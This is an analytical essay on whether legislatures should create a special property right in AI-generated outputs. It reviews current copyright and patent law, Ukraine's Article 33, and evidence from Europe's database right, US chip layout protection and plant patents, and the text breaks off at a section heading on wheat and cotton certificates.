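# Property rights in AI outputs: effects on investment, automation, market concentration and the division of gains

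## What a right over machine outputs would be, and who has proposed one

A sui generis ("of its own kind") right is a property right made for one kind of subject matter, outside ordinary copyright and patent law. Legislatures have created such rights for chip designs, plant varieties and databases. Some scholars, lawyers and companies now want one for AI-generated output, or an "output right" for short. AI-generated output here means text, images, sound, code, data, designs or inventions that an AI system produces without enough human contribution to count as a person's own work. Ukraine has had an output right since January 2023.

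Supporters expect an output right to draw investment into AI. Opponents expect it to speed up automation, the shift of tasks from people to machines, and to concentrate economic power in the firms that own the machines. Both claims are about how property rights change behaviour, and governments have created enough tailored rights in the past to provide evidence on both.

Karl Milde called for a new type of protection for the products of computers in 1969, decades before generative AI, according to Bonadio, McDonagh and Dinev's *Copyright in works created by artificial intelligence between creativity and investments* (2023). The idea has remained a minority position. The U.S. Copyright Office asked for views on AI in 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether AI output should have copyright. The vast majority of those thought existing law adequate, according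 to the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025).

The quantity of material at stake has since grown, above all in software. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, collects the companies' own figures. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI puts the share at his company at roughly 80%. If none of that code can have an owner, much of a very profitable industry now depends on public-domain code, which anyone may copy and use without permission. The figures somewhat overstate how much code has no owner, because they include code that engineers specified, selected and corrected. Some of it will be AI-assisted work in which a person's own creative choices are visible, and ordinary copyright can cover that work.

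### Why copyable goods are a special case

Nearly all the cost of a film, a program or a drug formula lies in the first copy, and further copies cost next to nothing. A firm that copies one can therefore sell it for little more than the cost of copying. The originator, forced to match that price, never earns back the cost of the first copy, and a person who expects this may not make the thing at all. The usual remedy is exclusivity, the legal power to stop others from copying or selling something for a set time. Catanzaro (2023), in *Beyond Incentives*, describes the copyright version as an incentive theory, in which monopoly profits motivate people to create and free riders would otherwise deter them.

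Exclusivity lets an owner charge a price that keeps some people from using the product. Suppose a program costs $60,000 to write and nothing to copy, and 20,000 people would take it for free, with 1,000 dropping out for every dollar added to the price. An owner with exclusivity earns most by charging $10. At that price 10,000 people buy, revenue is $100,000, and $40,000 remains after the cost of writing. That $40,000 is rent, income beyond what was needed to get the work done. The other 10,000 people would have paid less than $10, so they go without, although serving them would cost nothing. The value lost is about $50,000.

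Whether the bargain is a good one depends on what would have happened without it. With exclusivity, buyers gain $50,000 in value above the price and the owner gains $40,000, for a total of $90,000. Without it, the total would have been $140,000 if somebody had written the program anyway and let everyone copy it, and zero if nobody had written it. These figures leave out the burden of finding and paying the owner, which falls on anyone who wants to build on the program.

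If an AI system writes the same program for $600, exclusivity still brings in $100,000, so the rent rises to $99,400. The producer needs only $600 to break even, and a few weeks' head start over imitators might supply that. Xiyin Tang and colleagues argued to the U.S. Copyright Office that when both the fixed and the variable cost of a work are effectively zero, its producer can compete with imitators without legal protection.

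The argument is strong for output whose only cost is generating it, and weaker when there are other costs. A molecule that a model proposes in a minute still needs years of trials, and a rival could copy it after someone else had paid for them. Finding one usable design among a thousand poor ones also costs money. Training the model is a huge first-copy cost too, but the developer (the firm that trains the model) can recover it by selling access and can keep the model secret, so it does not obviously need a right in the model's outputs.

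### What the law gives AI output now

American copyright covers only what a person has authored. The leading case concerns "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture produced by a system called the Creativity Machine. The system's builder, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, tried to register the picture with the machine as author, and the Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, cautions that the Supreme Court has still not addressed whether copyright requires a human author. The case was also unusual in that the trial court treated Thaler as having played no role in generating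 the picture.

Most people who use these systems contribute something to the output, and the harder dispute is over how much they must contribute to hold copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person sufficient control over the result. Copyright covers the parts a person visibly contributed, along with any creative arrangement or alteration of the machine's material. In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it therefore covers the text and layout but not the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney made. Jason Allen was refused registration for the image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* even after more than 600 rounds of prompting, according to *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025).

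The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. It held that a user of the image generator Stable Diffusion was the author of the resulting picture, because choosing over 150 prompts and making later adjustments expressed the user's own intellectual effort. Both authorities accept that only humans can be authors, but they disagree about whether directing a model with words is authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that the Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. A court in Shenzhen had earlier found copyright in a series of AI-produced news articles, which Bonadio and colleagues read as a sign that companies will claim full copyright in machine output wherever no narrower right is available.

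In the European Union, the Court of Justice asks whether a work is its author's "own intellectual creation", reflecting free and creative choices. Most member states told the Council of the EU in 2024 that existing principles were adequate and that AI output needed no new protection. The United Kingdom and a handful of other common-law countries are the exception, with statutes that treat whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's copyright office accepts that an AI-generated work can have copyright, but rejected an application that named the AI system DABUS as author after the system's creator refused to change the named author.

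Patent law in the United States follows the same human rule. *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued on 26 November 2025, treats AI systems as tools and allows only natural persons as inventors. It withdrew guidance from February 2024 that had used a test for joint inventors to judge how much a person had contributed alongside an AI. According to Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, that test now applies only between humans, and what counts is whether a person formed a definite and complete idea of the invention. The rule may constrain firms less than it appears to, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. A firm that puts a scientist's name on a machine's idea therefore runs into trouble mainly if somebody later challenges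 it.

### Ukraine's right

Ukraine's parliament adopted a new copyright law in December 2022, and Article 33 creates a right in "non-original objects generated by a computer program". An object qualifies if it differs from existing similar objects and a program formed it without a person's direct participation. The article excludes works that people create with the help of computers, which ordinary copyright covers.

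The right arises when the output is generated and lasts 25 years, counted from 1 January of the following year. It carries the same economic rights as copyright and the same exceptions for free use, but none of an author's personal rights, such as the right to credit. The holder can sell or license it. The law lists as possible holders the program's authors, their heirs, anyone who has bought the economic rights to the program, and its lawful users, and it lets the parties decide by contract who holds the right. In the ordinary case where someone pays to use a hosted model and no contract term covers the output, both the developer and the paying user are possible holders. The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024) criticises the article for this ambiguity.

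A second difficulty is the condition that the holder must respect the rights in any works used to generate the object. The IPKat takes this to include the material on which a developer trained the program. A user has no obvious way to prove that the training was lawful, particularly since Ukraine's exception for text and data mining covers only research. On that reading, unlicensed books in a training set could undermine the right in everything the model produces. The law also requires anyone who generates a new object from a protected machine-made one to respect the first holder's right.

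No register exists for the right. The Ukrainian office has registered several books that contain AI-generated pictures, the first a collection called "Easter cards", but there it registered the editor's copyright in the collection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right*, Mayidanyk examined the draft law and argued that protecting substantial investment is the only possible justification for such a right, but found the draft unclear on what investment would count. The enacted Article 33 contains no investment test, so an image that cost a fraction of a cent gets the same 25 years of protection as one that cost far more.

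Ukraine so far offers little evidence about economic effects. Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, know of no landmark Ukrainian copyright decision involving AI. The country has also been at war for as long as the law has existed, and the war would far outweigh any effect of the law on investment. The right may also change, because The IPKat expects that Ukraine will have to amend it before joining the EU.

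### The choices a legislator faces

A right could differ from Article 33 in several ways, such as scope and duration, and these differences would change its effects considerably. The most detailed alternative comes from Bonadio and colleagues, who propose a thin right that would stop only literal copying and expire after perhaps three years. The three-year figure came from Dutch delegates to the International Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property (AIPPI), a body of intellectual property practitioners, in 2019.

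A right over machine outputs could cover everything a machine produces or only certain fields, such as music or inventions. It also needs a threshold for protection. Bonadio and colleagues would ask judges to decide whether an output is sufficiently distinguishable from earlier works, regardless of who or what made it. The threshold has to be compatible with ordinary copyright, because anyone who can plausibly claim human authorship will prefer copyright, which lasts longer and is stronger. A weak output right may then mainly cover material for which nobody bothered to claim copyright.

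The choice of first owner probably matters most for economic power. AIPPI's British group, as Bonadio and colleagues report, distinguished two principles. One gives the right to the person closest to the creative result, who might be the programmer, the trainer, or the person who sets the goal, picks the data or selects the best output. The other, which the group preferred for its legal certainty, gives it to whoever invested in the project. In commercial terms the candidates are the developer, the deployer (the firm that builds a product on the model) and the user who prompts it. If developers own the output, a few firms acquire rights over what millions of customers generate. Bonadio and colleagues fear that such firms might restrict access to their systems so that they remain the owners of whatever those systems make. Ownership by users spreads the rights more widely at the start, although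 some users are large studios with large computing budgets.

The duration and scope of the right determine how much income it can yield. A human composer could immediately rework a machine's tune under a three-year right against literal copying, but not under 25 years of full economic rights. Scope also determines what happens when two people get nearly the same output from the same model. A right against copying would leave the second person free to use the output if they generated it independently, but a patent-style right would not. If the right also covered distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, a developer could use property law against rivals who train on its model's outputs. That would make the right much more valuable to large developers than any income from selling pictures.

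A right over machine outputs could arise automatically, as in Ukraine, or require registration. Because generation is nearly free, automatic rights let the number of protected objects grow without limit, and a person who finds an image online cannot tell whether anyone owns it, or who. A modest registration fee would confine the right to outputs from which someone expects to earn money. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the U.S. Copyright Office that a special right might allow faster and cheaper registration, with less paperwork to show which parts of a work came from AI.

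### What people expect such a right to do

Supporters of protection argue that it encourages investment. Ryan Abbott told the Copyright Office that the purpose of copyright supports protecting AI-generated works because "the public interest trumps any direct benefit to authors". By Elmahjub's account, Abbott and Rothman's *Disrupting Creativity* (2023) would go as far as recognising the AI as author, with a person or company holding title on its behalf. IPWatchdog's *We Need a Copyright Reboot for Robots* (2023) argues that protecting only human-made works would be "a major disincentive" to using and developing AI in creative work, and that fewer works would reach the public. In *Nature* in 2022, Alexandra George and Toby Walsh proposed a new form of intellectual property designed for AI-generated inventions, out of concern that funders would hold back from research with AI inventors if they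 could not secure a return. Some add that refusing protection could shrink the public domain in the long run, because works that nobody makes never enter it.

The right is meant to encourage the people who pay for the machine, so the common reply that computers need no encouragement doesn't answer the argument. A better reply is that people have invested without the right. Bonadio and colleagues observe that the United States leads the world in AI investment without one. This shows that the right was unnecessary for the investment that happened, but it doesn't show whether particular kinds of output, such as a molecule that needs trials, are going undeveloped for lack of exclusive rights.

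A second group expects such a right to do harm. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, warned that incentives for AI content "could obliterate the markets for much human creation", and the Authors Guild said that equal protection would encourage producers to flood the market until copyright no longer worked as an incentive for people. At present, a publisher who replaces an illustrator with a model cannot stop others copying the picture, which is a small reason to keep the illustrator. An output right would remove that reason. There is also a worry about concentrated ownership, since the firms best placed to generate protected material at scale are already large. Carys Craig and Ian Kerr oppose the right for a different reason. In Elmahjub's summary, they regard authorship as a relation between people who communicate, call the "AI author" a category mistake, and conclude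 that the works belong to everyone. Elmahjub adds that copyright in raw output would enclose the digital commons on an unprecedented scale.

The part of this case that concerns human artists faces a serious difficulty. Output that anyone may copy is free, and a free substitute may undercut a living illustrator more than one whose owner charges for it. Whether exclusivity helps or hurts human creators therefore depends on whether it does more to raise the price of machine work or to increase the amount of it, and argument alone will not settle which effect is larger.

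Others think an output right would change very little. Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts openly available models, told the U.S. Copyright Office that "very little to no innovation in generative AI" comes from the hope of copyright in outputs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association pointed instead to commercial need and the advantage of being first. Both are interested parties, and their statements date from 2023, when AI wrote far less commercial code than it does now. The Office agreed that the case for new incentives had not been made, noting that developers can already protect their software with patents, copyright and trade secrecy. It also shared the worry about human authors, which places it partly with the opponents. Guadamuz suggests that existing law may already be able to cover much of this material. If courts elsewhere come to treat prompting as the Beijing court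 did, an output right would add protection only for material that no person shaped.

These disagreements come down to four questions that can be tested separately. The investment question is whether spending on new works, data or inventions rises after a right is introduced, compared with similar fields or countries without one. The automation question is whether firms hand more tasks to machines when machine output earns exclusivity, which is possible even if total investment stays flat. The concentration question is who ends up holding the rights and whether new firms find it harder to enter. The distribution question is how the income is split among owners, workers and buyers. A right can change one of these outcomes without changing another. In the example of the $600 program, the right does not affect the decision to write it, but it turns nearly $100,000 of what buyers would have enjoyed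 for free into income for the owner.

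## Europe's database right and its evaluations

In March 1996 the European Union created a property right in collections of data. The United States, which dominated the database industry, had no such right and has never adopted one. Boyle (2004), in the newspaper column *A natural experiment*, called this a rare test case for intellectual property policy. Boyle asked whether Europe's database industry had grown faster since 1996 while America's languished, whether the firms that benefited were producing databases they would not have produced otherwise, and whether the right was promoting competition and innovation or stifling them. The evidence since then offers little support for the claim that the right raised investment. The effects on competition have been better than critics feared, largely because a court ruling narrowed the right in 2004.

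### What the directive protects

The Database Directive defines a database as a collection of independent items, arranged systematically and individually accessible. Telephone directories, legal collections and websites that list used cars all qualify. Ordinary copyright covers the selection or arrangement of the items when it reflects the author's own creative choices, but leaves the contents free for others to use. The sui generis right covers the contents and requires no creativity.

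The right lets a maker who has made a "substantial investment" in obtaining, verifying or presenting the data stop others from extracting or re-using all or a substantial part of the database. Hugenholtz (2005), in *Abuse of Database Right*, explains obtaining as collecting, verifying as checking, correcting and updating, and presenting as work such as scanning paper files or designing a user interface. Lawful users may take insubstantial parts unless they do so repeatedly and systematically, and a contract cannot remove that freedom. The right belongs to whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, a rule close to the one AIPPI's British group later preferred for ownership of AI output.

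The directive therefore has the investment test that Ukraine's Article 33 lacks, but national courts have set a low threshold for it. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted €4,000 as a substantial investment, and a court in Rome accepted the work of entering and revising 4,000 records. *Database Protection and Academic Research* (Onsrud, 2001) cites a German case in which an alphabetical list of 251 web links counted as a database.

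Protection lasts 15 years from the completion of the database, or from its publication if that comes later. Any substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term, and the directive's preamble suggests that even a thorough check of the existing contents is enough. Hugenholtz concludes that a regularly updated database has permanent protection, as a trade mark does. This matters much more for online databases that change every day than it did when the typical product was a CD-ROM that went out of date.

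Before the 1996 directive, Britain and Ireland gave copyright to compilations for the labour that went into them, a standard lawyers call "sweat of the brow", while countries such as France required creativity. *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive* cites an estimate that Britain had half of Europe's market for online database services in 1992. The Commission proposed the directive partly because it took Britain's lead as a sign that stronger protection helps the industry, although British publishers also had the advantage of the English language.

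The other comparison was with the United States, which produced 56% of commercial CD-ROM titles in the early 1990s, against Europe's 15%. It suggested the opposite, because American law gave such databases very little protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feist* in 1991 that unoriginal compilations of facts cannot have copyright, and Congress has since let several database bills lapse. The Commission nevertheless expected the new right to narrow the gap, on the familiar ground that facts are expensive to collect and cheap to copy.

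The directive also raised the threshold for copyright in databases to the continental standard throughout the EU. In Britain and Ireland, the new right therefore largely replaced older protection, while in France it covered databases that previously had no protection. Makers based outside the EU qualify for the right only if their country has a special agreement with the EU.

### Counting databases

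In an early study for Canada's industry ministry, dated May 2001, Stephen Maurer used the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalogue, to compare 1,164 database providers in Canada, the United States, Britain, Germany and France between 1993 and 2001. Maurer also interviewed scholars, officials, lawyers and executives who knew the directive at first hand. According to Onsrud, Maurer found that the new national laws brought one-time jumps in database production and in the number of new firms, and that growth had been back at its earlier rate since 1999. Maurer advised Canada to wait for clearer results. Maurer, Hugenholtz and Onsrud presented the argument in the journal *Science* later that year.

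A single jump could have occurred because the right made a stock of marginal projects profitable, in which case Europe would have been permanently better supplied if the extra databases stayed on the market. But firms may instead have brought forward launches they had already planned.

Data from the next few years supported the less favourable reading. According to the European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), the first official evaluation, the same directory listed 3,092 EU databases in 1998, the deadline for passing national laws, then 4,085 in 2001 and 3,095 in 2004. The decline began as the last member states finished putting the right into law. Between 2002 and 2004 Europe's share of entries fell from 33% to 24%, while the American share rose from 62% to 72%. The collapse of internet companies after 2000 affected both Europe and the United States,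 so it does not easily explain Europe's falling share. The Commission conceded that the right had "no proven impact" on database production.

The European Commission extended the count to 2013 in its second evaluation. European entries rose steeply between 2004 and 2008, which the Commission links to older databases going online, and fell from 2011. In 2013 the directory listed 4,684 databases from Europe and 14,604 from the United States. That is about three American databases for each European one, much the same ratio as in 2004, although the Commission had hoped to close the gap.

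All of this evidence comes from one catalogue. Makers hold the right without registering anything, so nobody knows how many protected databases exist. Neither the Commission's contractor nor the firms it consulted could suggest a better source. The catalogue counts a worldwide legal service and a small trade list as one entry each. A publisher that merges three CD-ROMs into one better online service lowers the count by two. The catalogue also omits databases that firms keep for their own use, though this matters less because the Commission designed the right mainly for databases that publishers sell. The comparison with the United States has no figures for 2005 to 2007 and joins two separate compilations, so some of the later rise may come from a change in counting.

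There is also no clean control group. American publishers have a larger home market with one main language, and might have pulled ahead under any European law. A difference-in-differences study of countries that gained protection, such as France, against Britain and Ireland, which already had something similar, would be more useful than a comparison of continents, which hides this contrast by pooling the member states. Even its results would be hard to interpret, because the national laws came into force during the internet boom.

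Directory counts this crude would probably miss a 5% rise in output or an improvement in quality, but they would probably show a lasting expansion large enough to bring Europe noticeably closer to the United States, which was the original aim of the database right.

### Why publishers want to keep it

Publishers have defended the right throughout. The Commission surveyed the European database industry in August and September 2005, with a sample of 101. Most respondents believed that the right had brought legal certainty, cut the cost of protecting databases and created business opportunities. Publishers called it crucial to their continued success.

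Database owners' main argument for the right, as they told the Commission in 2017, is that it protects them against people with whom they have no contract. A publisher's terms bind its customers, but a rival that scrapes its website, copying the contents automatically, may never have agreed to any terms. Owners also valued having one set of rules across the EU, since elsewhere they must rely on a mix of other protections. The right's protection is incomplete, because copying is expensive to prove when the copier reformats the data or merges it with other material.

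When asked about investment, however, most database owners in a 2017 online survey by the Commission's contractor said that the directive had not influenced their decisions to collect data, set up a database or check its contents. In a separate public consultation, 50.8% of owners thought that the right had encouraged investment or production. Among all respondents, 41.3% agreed and 45.2% disagreed. Experts said that licensing contracts generally ignore the right and that firms mostly use it in disputes. The library federation EBLIDA wrote in its *Response to Commission evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2006) that Europe had coped with the directive's wide scope "by almost totally ignoring it".

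These surveys are weak evidence in either direction. The public consultation drew only 113 replies, 17 of them from publishers. Fisher, Chicot and colleagues ran the online survey and warn in *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (2018) that their sample does not represent everyone who makes or uses databases. They report 237 responses, while the Commission gives 171 for the same survey. The Commission's document also gives conflicting figures on whether publishers think contract law gives them more certainty than the right does. In one passage 78.6% of them reject the idea, and in another 75% accept it.

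A firm can sincerely support a right that never changed what it produced, as the owner of the $600 program would. Publishers can reply that the right works like insurance, and that a firm may invest without thinking about it yet suffer if it disappeared. Surveys cannot rule this out. But American publishers manage without such a right, and Boyle reports that many database companies there joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in opposing a similar one. They thought contracts, passwords and tied services protected them well enough, and they feared strong protection would keep them from using facts they needed for new products.

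Fisher and colleagues advised the Commission to consider abolition. If the right stayed, they suggested considering a five-year term that a maker could renew without limit by registering the database and depositing a copy. The Commission left the right unchanged. It judged that limited reform would be "largely disproportionate" to the small problems it had found, and that everyone valued having common rules. In 2005 it had predicted considerable industry resistance to repeal. Mark Davison, who wrote *Database Protection*, calls the directive's adoption a mistake and says such a right is almost impossible to withdraw, in a passage that Onsrud quotes in a later update. A legislature testing an output right would face the same difficulty unless it wrote an expiry date into the law.

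### Sole-source data and the 2004 ruling

Boyle's question about competition raises a problem peculiar to facts, because competitors cannot always obtain the same facts independently. Only a football league can produce its fixture list, for example, whereas a novelist who may not copy a rival's love story can write another. Hugenholtz argued that when a database is the only source of its contents, a right over the database becomes a monopoly over the information and over any product that depends on it.

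The Commission had foreseen this danger. Its first proposal, in 1992, would have prohibited only unfair extraction for commercial purposes. It would also have required the owner of a published sole-source database to license it on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The adopted directive contained neither safeguard, and telephone operators, broadcasters and organisers of sporting events later claimed the right.

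In the Netherlands, broadcasters refused to license their programme listings to the newspaper *De Telegraaf*. The Dutch competition authority imposed a provisional licence, and the civil courts also found the refusal abusive. But an administrative court struck down the authority's decision. The dispute lasted almost a decade, so general competition law was a slow substitute for the missing clause.

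The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed the database right on 9 November 2004. The British Horseracing Board, which drew up the lists of runners for British races, had sued the bookmaker William Hill for using its data in online betting. The Court held that the money spent on drawing up those lists, and on the checks this involved, was not an investment in obtaining or verifying the contents of a database. *Open exchange of scientific knowledge and European copyright* explains that obtaining means finding and collecting existing material, so the cost of creating the material does not count. Three rulings on football fixture lists applied the same reasoning that day.

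The decisions took the right away from most "spin-off" databases, which a firm produces as a by-product of its main business. Publishers who gather data from outside sources kept it. The economic reasoning is that the right would have let sports leagues and racing authorities charge bookmakers and newspapers for fixtures and lists of runners that they would draw up anyway. Sports bodies still want the law changed. In the 2017 consultation, 35% of respondents called the effect of the rulings positive and 34% called it negative.

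In 2018 the European Commission reported no evidence that the right interfered significantly with competition or locked up data, and it attributed much of this to the Court's 2004 rulings. The finding therefore applies to the right only after the Court had excluded the most dangerous cases. A right in AI outputs would reward investment in creating new material, which is the kind of investment the Court excluded. The danger to competition would be small for most pictures, because a rival can usually generate a close substitute, but greater for outputs that depend on data or a model that only one firm has.

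Some problems remained after the rulings. Austria's government claimed the right over its official company register, and French local authorities used it to deny genealogical records to a website until France's highest administrative court ruled against this in 2017. Three quarters of the academic respondents to the consultation thought the directive struck the wrong balance, though there were only nine of them. A 2019 copyright directive has since eased one of their complaints by adding exceptions for text and data mining that also apply to the database right.

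Database users worried more about prices and contract terms than about the right itself. In a 2015 case about flight data from Ryanair's website, the Court held that the directive's guarantees for users do not apply to databases that do not qualify for protection. Where national contract law allows, the owner of an unprotected database can therefore restrict its use by contract, on stricter terms than the owner of a protected one could impose.

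### From sensor data to the Data Act

Sensors have blurred the line between obtaining data and creating it. A thermometer arguably records a fact that already exists, while an industrial robot's log of its own movements looks more like created data. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a motorway company had a right in its toll data, because the company had paid to record cars already on the road and to process the records. An English court later recognised a right in data that observers record at live football matches, such as goals, passes and fouls. Under the 2004 test, a million customer records that an AI model invents would probably not be protected, but a million existing invoices that a model reads and tabulates might be.

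In January 2017 the Commission suggested a broader "data producer's right" over machine-generated data that was non-personal or anonymised. The aim was more to make data easier to trade than to encourage firms to collect it, so that data would reach whoever could get the most value from it.

Economists were largely sceptical. Wolfgang Kerber had argued in *A New (Intellectual) Property Right for Non-Personal Data?* (2016) that there was no evidence of a general lack of incentives to produce data, and that exclusive rights could obstruct competition and later innovation. Data, like software, can be used by any number of firms at once, so exclusive rights to either can prevent uses that would not interfere with the holder's own.

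The data producer's right would also have needed an owner, and a connected car's manufacturer, driver and several component suppliers all have some claim to its data. The database right favours whoever took the financial risk. By 2018 the Commission doubted that this was the best rule for a data economy, and it never proposed a law to create the new right.

It turned instead to rights of access. In preparing the Data Act, a law on who may use the data that connected devices generate, it commissioned a further review of the database right. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022) compared the existing law with four alternatives:

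- taking machine-generated data out of the database right altogether;
- taking it out, and also judging infringement of the remaining databases by the economic harm to the maker;
- taking it out, but giving its holders a lighter protection against unfair use, modelled on trade secrets;
- extending the right to cover it fully.

The researchers used an online survey, interviews with businesses and a workshop with legal experts, and they acknowledged that there was little tangible evidence. They judged that the directive did not yet seriously obstruct the sharing of machine-generated data, but worried that owners might exploit the legal uncertainty later, as such data became an important input for AI. Survey respondents expected simple exclusion to bring large benefits at no extra cost. A few interviewees feared that firms would respond by guarding their data more closely, but most survey respondents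 did not expect this. These are predictions, many of them from people with a stake in the outcome, so they are weaker evidence than the directory counts, which are themselves poor.

The EU adopted the Data Act in December 2023, and most of it has applied since September 2025. It lets people and firms that use connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, obtain the data those products generate and pass it to others. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product or related service within the Act's scope. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the right to refuse a customer's request, and courts no longer have to decide whether a sensor obtains such data or creates it. Text and records written by a language model do not normally come from a connected product, so the 2004 test still governs databases of AI output.

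On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Data Act as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. The law firm Kennedys writes in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal does not appear to reopen the core rules on connected products. The changes were still only proposals in July 2026, when the law firm Greenberg Traurig published *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, and activeMind.legal cautions that the text may change significantly before it becomes law.

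## Chip designs and plant varieties: registrations, breeding budgets and yields

Before Europe created its database right, the United States created tailored rights for plants that growers multiply from cuttings (1930), seed crops (1970) and chip layouts (1984). Plants offer better evidence than databases do, because agronomists measure yields every year and legal protection mattered far more for some crops than for others, which lets researchers compare them. The evidence on chips is thinner, mainly because chip makers made little use of their right.

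### Chip layouts

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. In the early 1980s, chipmakers printed each layer by shining light through a stencil called a mask. Designing a full set of masks could take a team of engineers years, but a rival could strip a finished chip layer by layer, photograph each one and make its own masks for a small fraction of the cost. Patents offered little protection because most layouts require skill but are not inventive enough to patent, and copyright generally does not cover the shape of useful articles. Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act in 1984 to fill this gap.

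The Act protects a "mask work", the series of related images that represents the three-dimensional pattern of a chip's layers. Its owner can stop others from reproducing the layout and from importing or selling chips that contain it. Protection lasts ten years from registration with the U.S. Copyright Office or from the first commercial sale, whichever comes first, but the owner loses it if they do not register within two years of that sale. The Act excludes layouts that are unoriginal or commonplace in the industry. It also does not protect a chip's function, so a rival may sell a chip that does the same job with a different layout.

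Competitors may copy a protected layout to study it, and may use what they learn in their own chip as long as the new layout is original. In practice, a competitor defends itself with records of its own design work, which a mere copier would not have. That defence failed in the best-known case, *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices*. AMD's engineers had documents showing their long work on a memory cell to match Brooktree's, but they adopted Brooktree's ten-transistor arrangement after looking at Brooktree's chip again. A jury found that AMD had infringed both the layout right and Brooktree's patents and awarded about $25 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992. In 2005 another appeals court upheld a verdict for the chip maker Altera against Clear Logic, which had copied the arrangement of functional blocks in Altera's chips. Few other layout disputes have reached a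 judgment.

Firms obtained far more semiconductor patents than layout registrations, and registrations dwindled from the 1990s although the industry kept growing. An owner who does not register a layout in time has no layout right to deter copying. The low number of registrations is therefore evidence against the idea that lawsuits were rare because the right deterred copying.

The Act's effect on spending on chip design is hard to test. Japan passed a similar law in 1985, and the European Community required its members to do so in 1986, partly because American law protected foreign layouts only on condition of reciprocity. Within a few years hardly any chip-making country lacked such a right, so none could serve as a control, as the United States does in the database comparison.

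Much of the neglect arose because chip makers relied more on other advantages. In surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, semiconductor research managers ranked lead time, secrecy and manufacturing skill above patents as ways to profit from a new product. A new production line turns out many defective chips, and the proportion falls with experience, so a firm that starts a year before an imitator has lower costs when the imitator enters. Copying also became harder as features shrank and layers multiplied, because a photographed layout was of little use to a firm without a nearly identical manufacturing process.

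Yet the same firms were taking out more patents. Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The Patent Paradox Revisited*, interviewed people in the industry and analysed 95 American semiconductor firms between 1979 and 1995. Patents per million dollars of research spending doubled, from about 0.3 in 1982 to 0.6 in 1992. They attribute the rise largely to defensive patenting. A firm that has invested heavily in a factory can lose a lot of money if another company's patent stops production, and it can negotiate better terms if it has patents of its own to trade. American courts strengthened patents in the 1980s, which raised that risk, and the firms with the most capital at stake quickly built up portfolios. The stronger patents also helped small firms that only design chips to enter the market, so they had opposing effects on concentration.

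No such race developed over mask works. The layout right can be enforced only against copiers, whereas a patent also covers firms that arrive at the same invention independently. A stock of registered layouts therefore gives its owner little to threaten other firms with.

### Roses and the Plant Patent Act

Breeders have more trouble preventing copying than chip makers do, because plants reproduce themselves. *Did Plant Patents Create the American Rose?* (Moser and Rhode, 2012) reports that developing a new rose took up to twelve years and that fewer than one seedling in a thousand succeeded commercially. A competitor who obtained a successful rose could turn 10 grafts in January into 1,000 by May. In the 1910s, the Stark Brothers nursery in Missouri put its first Golden Delicious apple tree in a large cage with a burglar alarm to prevent theft.

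The Plant Patent Act of 1930 gave breeders 17 years of exclusive rights over new varieties that growers multiply from cuttings, buds or grafts. It left out potatoes and other edible tubers, possibly because Congress did not want private monopolies over staple foods. The right covers only the propagation of one particular plant, not its seeds or other plants with the same characteristics. A variety does not have to be useful to qualify, and examiners were lenient, accepting 92% of applications in 1961–65, against 59% for ordinary patents on inventions.

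Patent counts probably overstate the Act's role in creating a rose industry. Nearly half of the 3,010 plant patents granted between 1931 and 1970 were for roses, and large commercial nurseries held most of those. But nurseries also patented defensively, since a firm that sold a new rose without patenting it risked a lawsuit from someone who patented it later. Moser and Rhode therefore used the American Rose Society's register of names, which confers no enforceable right and so gives nobody a strategic reason to file. Of 7,436 registrations between 1931 and 1970, only 18% matched a patent, or 16% without duplicate entries. American breeders' share of new roses fell from 39% between 1900 and 1930, when hobbyists and government scientists did much of the work, to 21% over the next four decades.

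Hutton takes a much more favourable view in *Plant Patents*, calling the Act "a tremendous step forward" and the 'Peace' rose the breakthrough with the greatest impact. But the French firm Meilland bred that rose, and the stock for its American partner left France on the last plane before the German occupation in 1940. The war cut off European imports and let American nurseries grow German and French patented roses without paying for licences. Moser and Rhode judge that access to European roses mattered at least as much as patents did.

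Their study has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the new right from the effects of the Depression and the war, which fell in the same decades. Counting registered names also gives a forgotten pink rose the same weight as 'Peace'. The study provides strong evidence against using patent counts to measure innovation, but weaker evidence that the Act achieved nothing.

### Certificates for wheat and cotton

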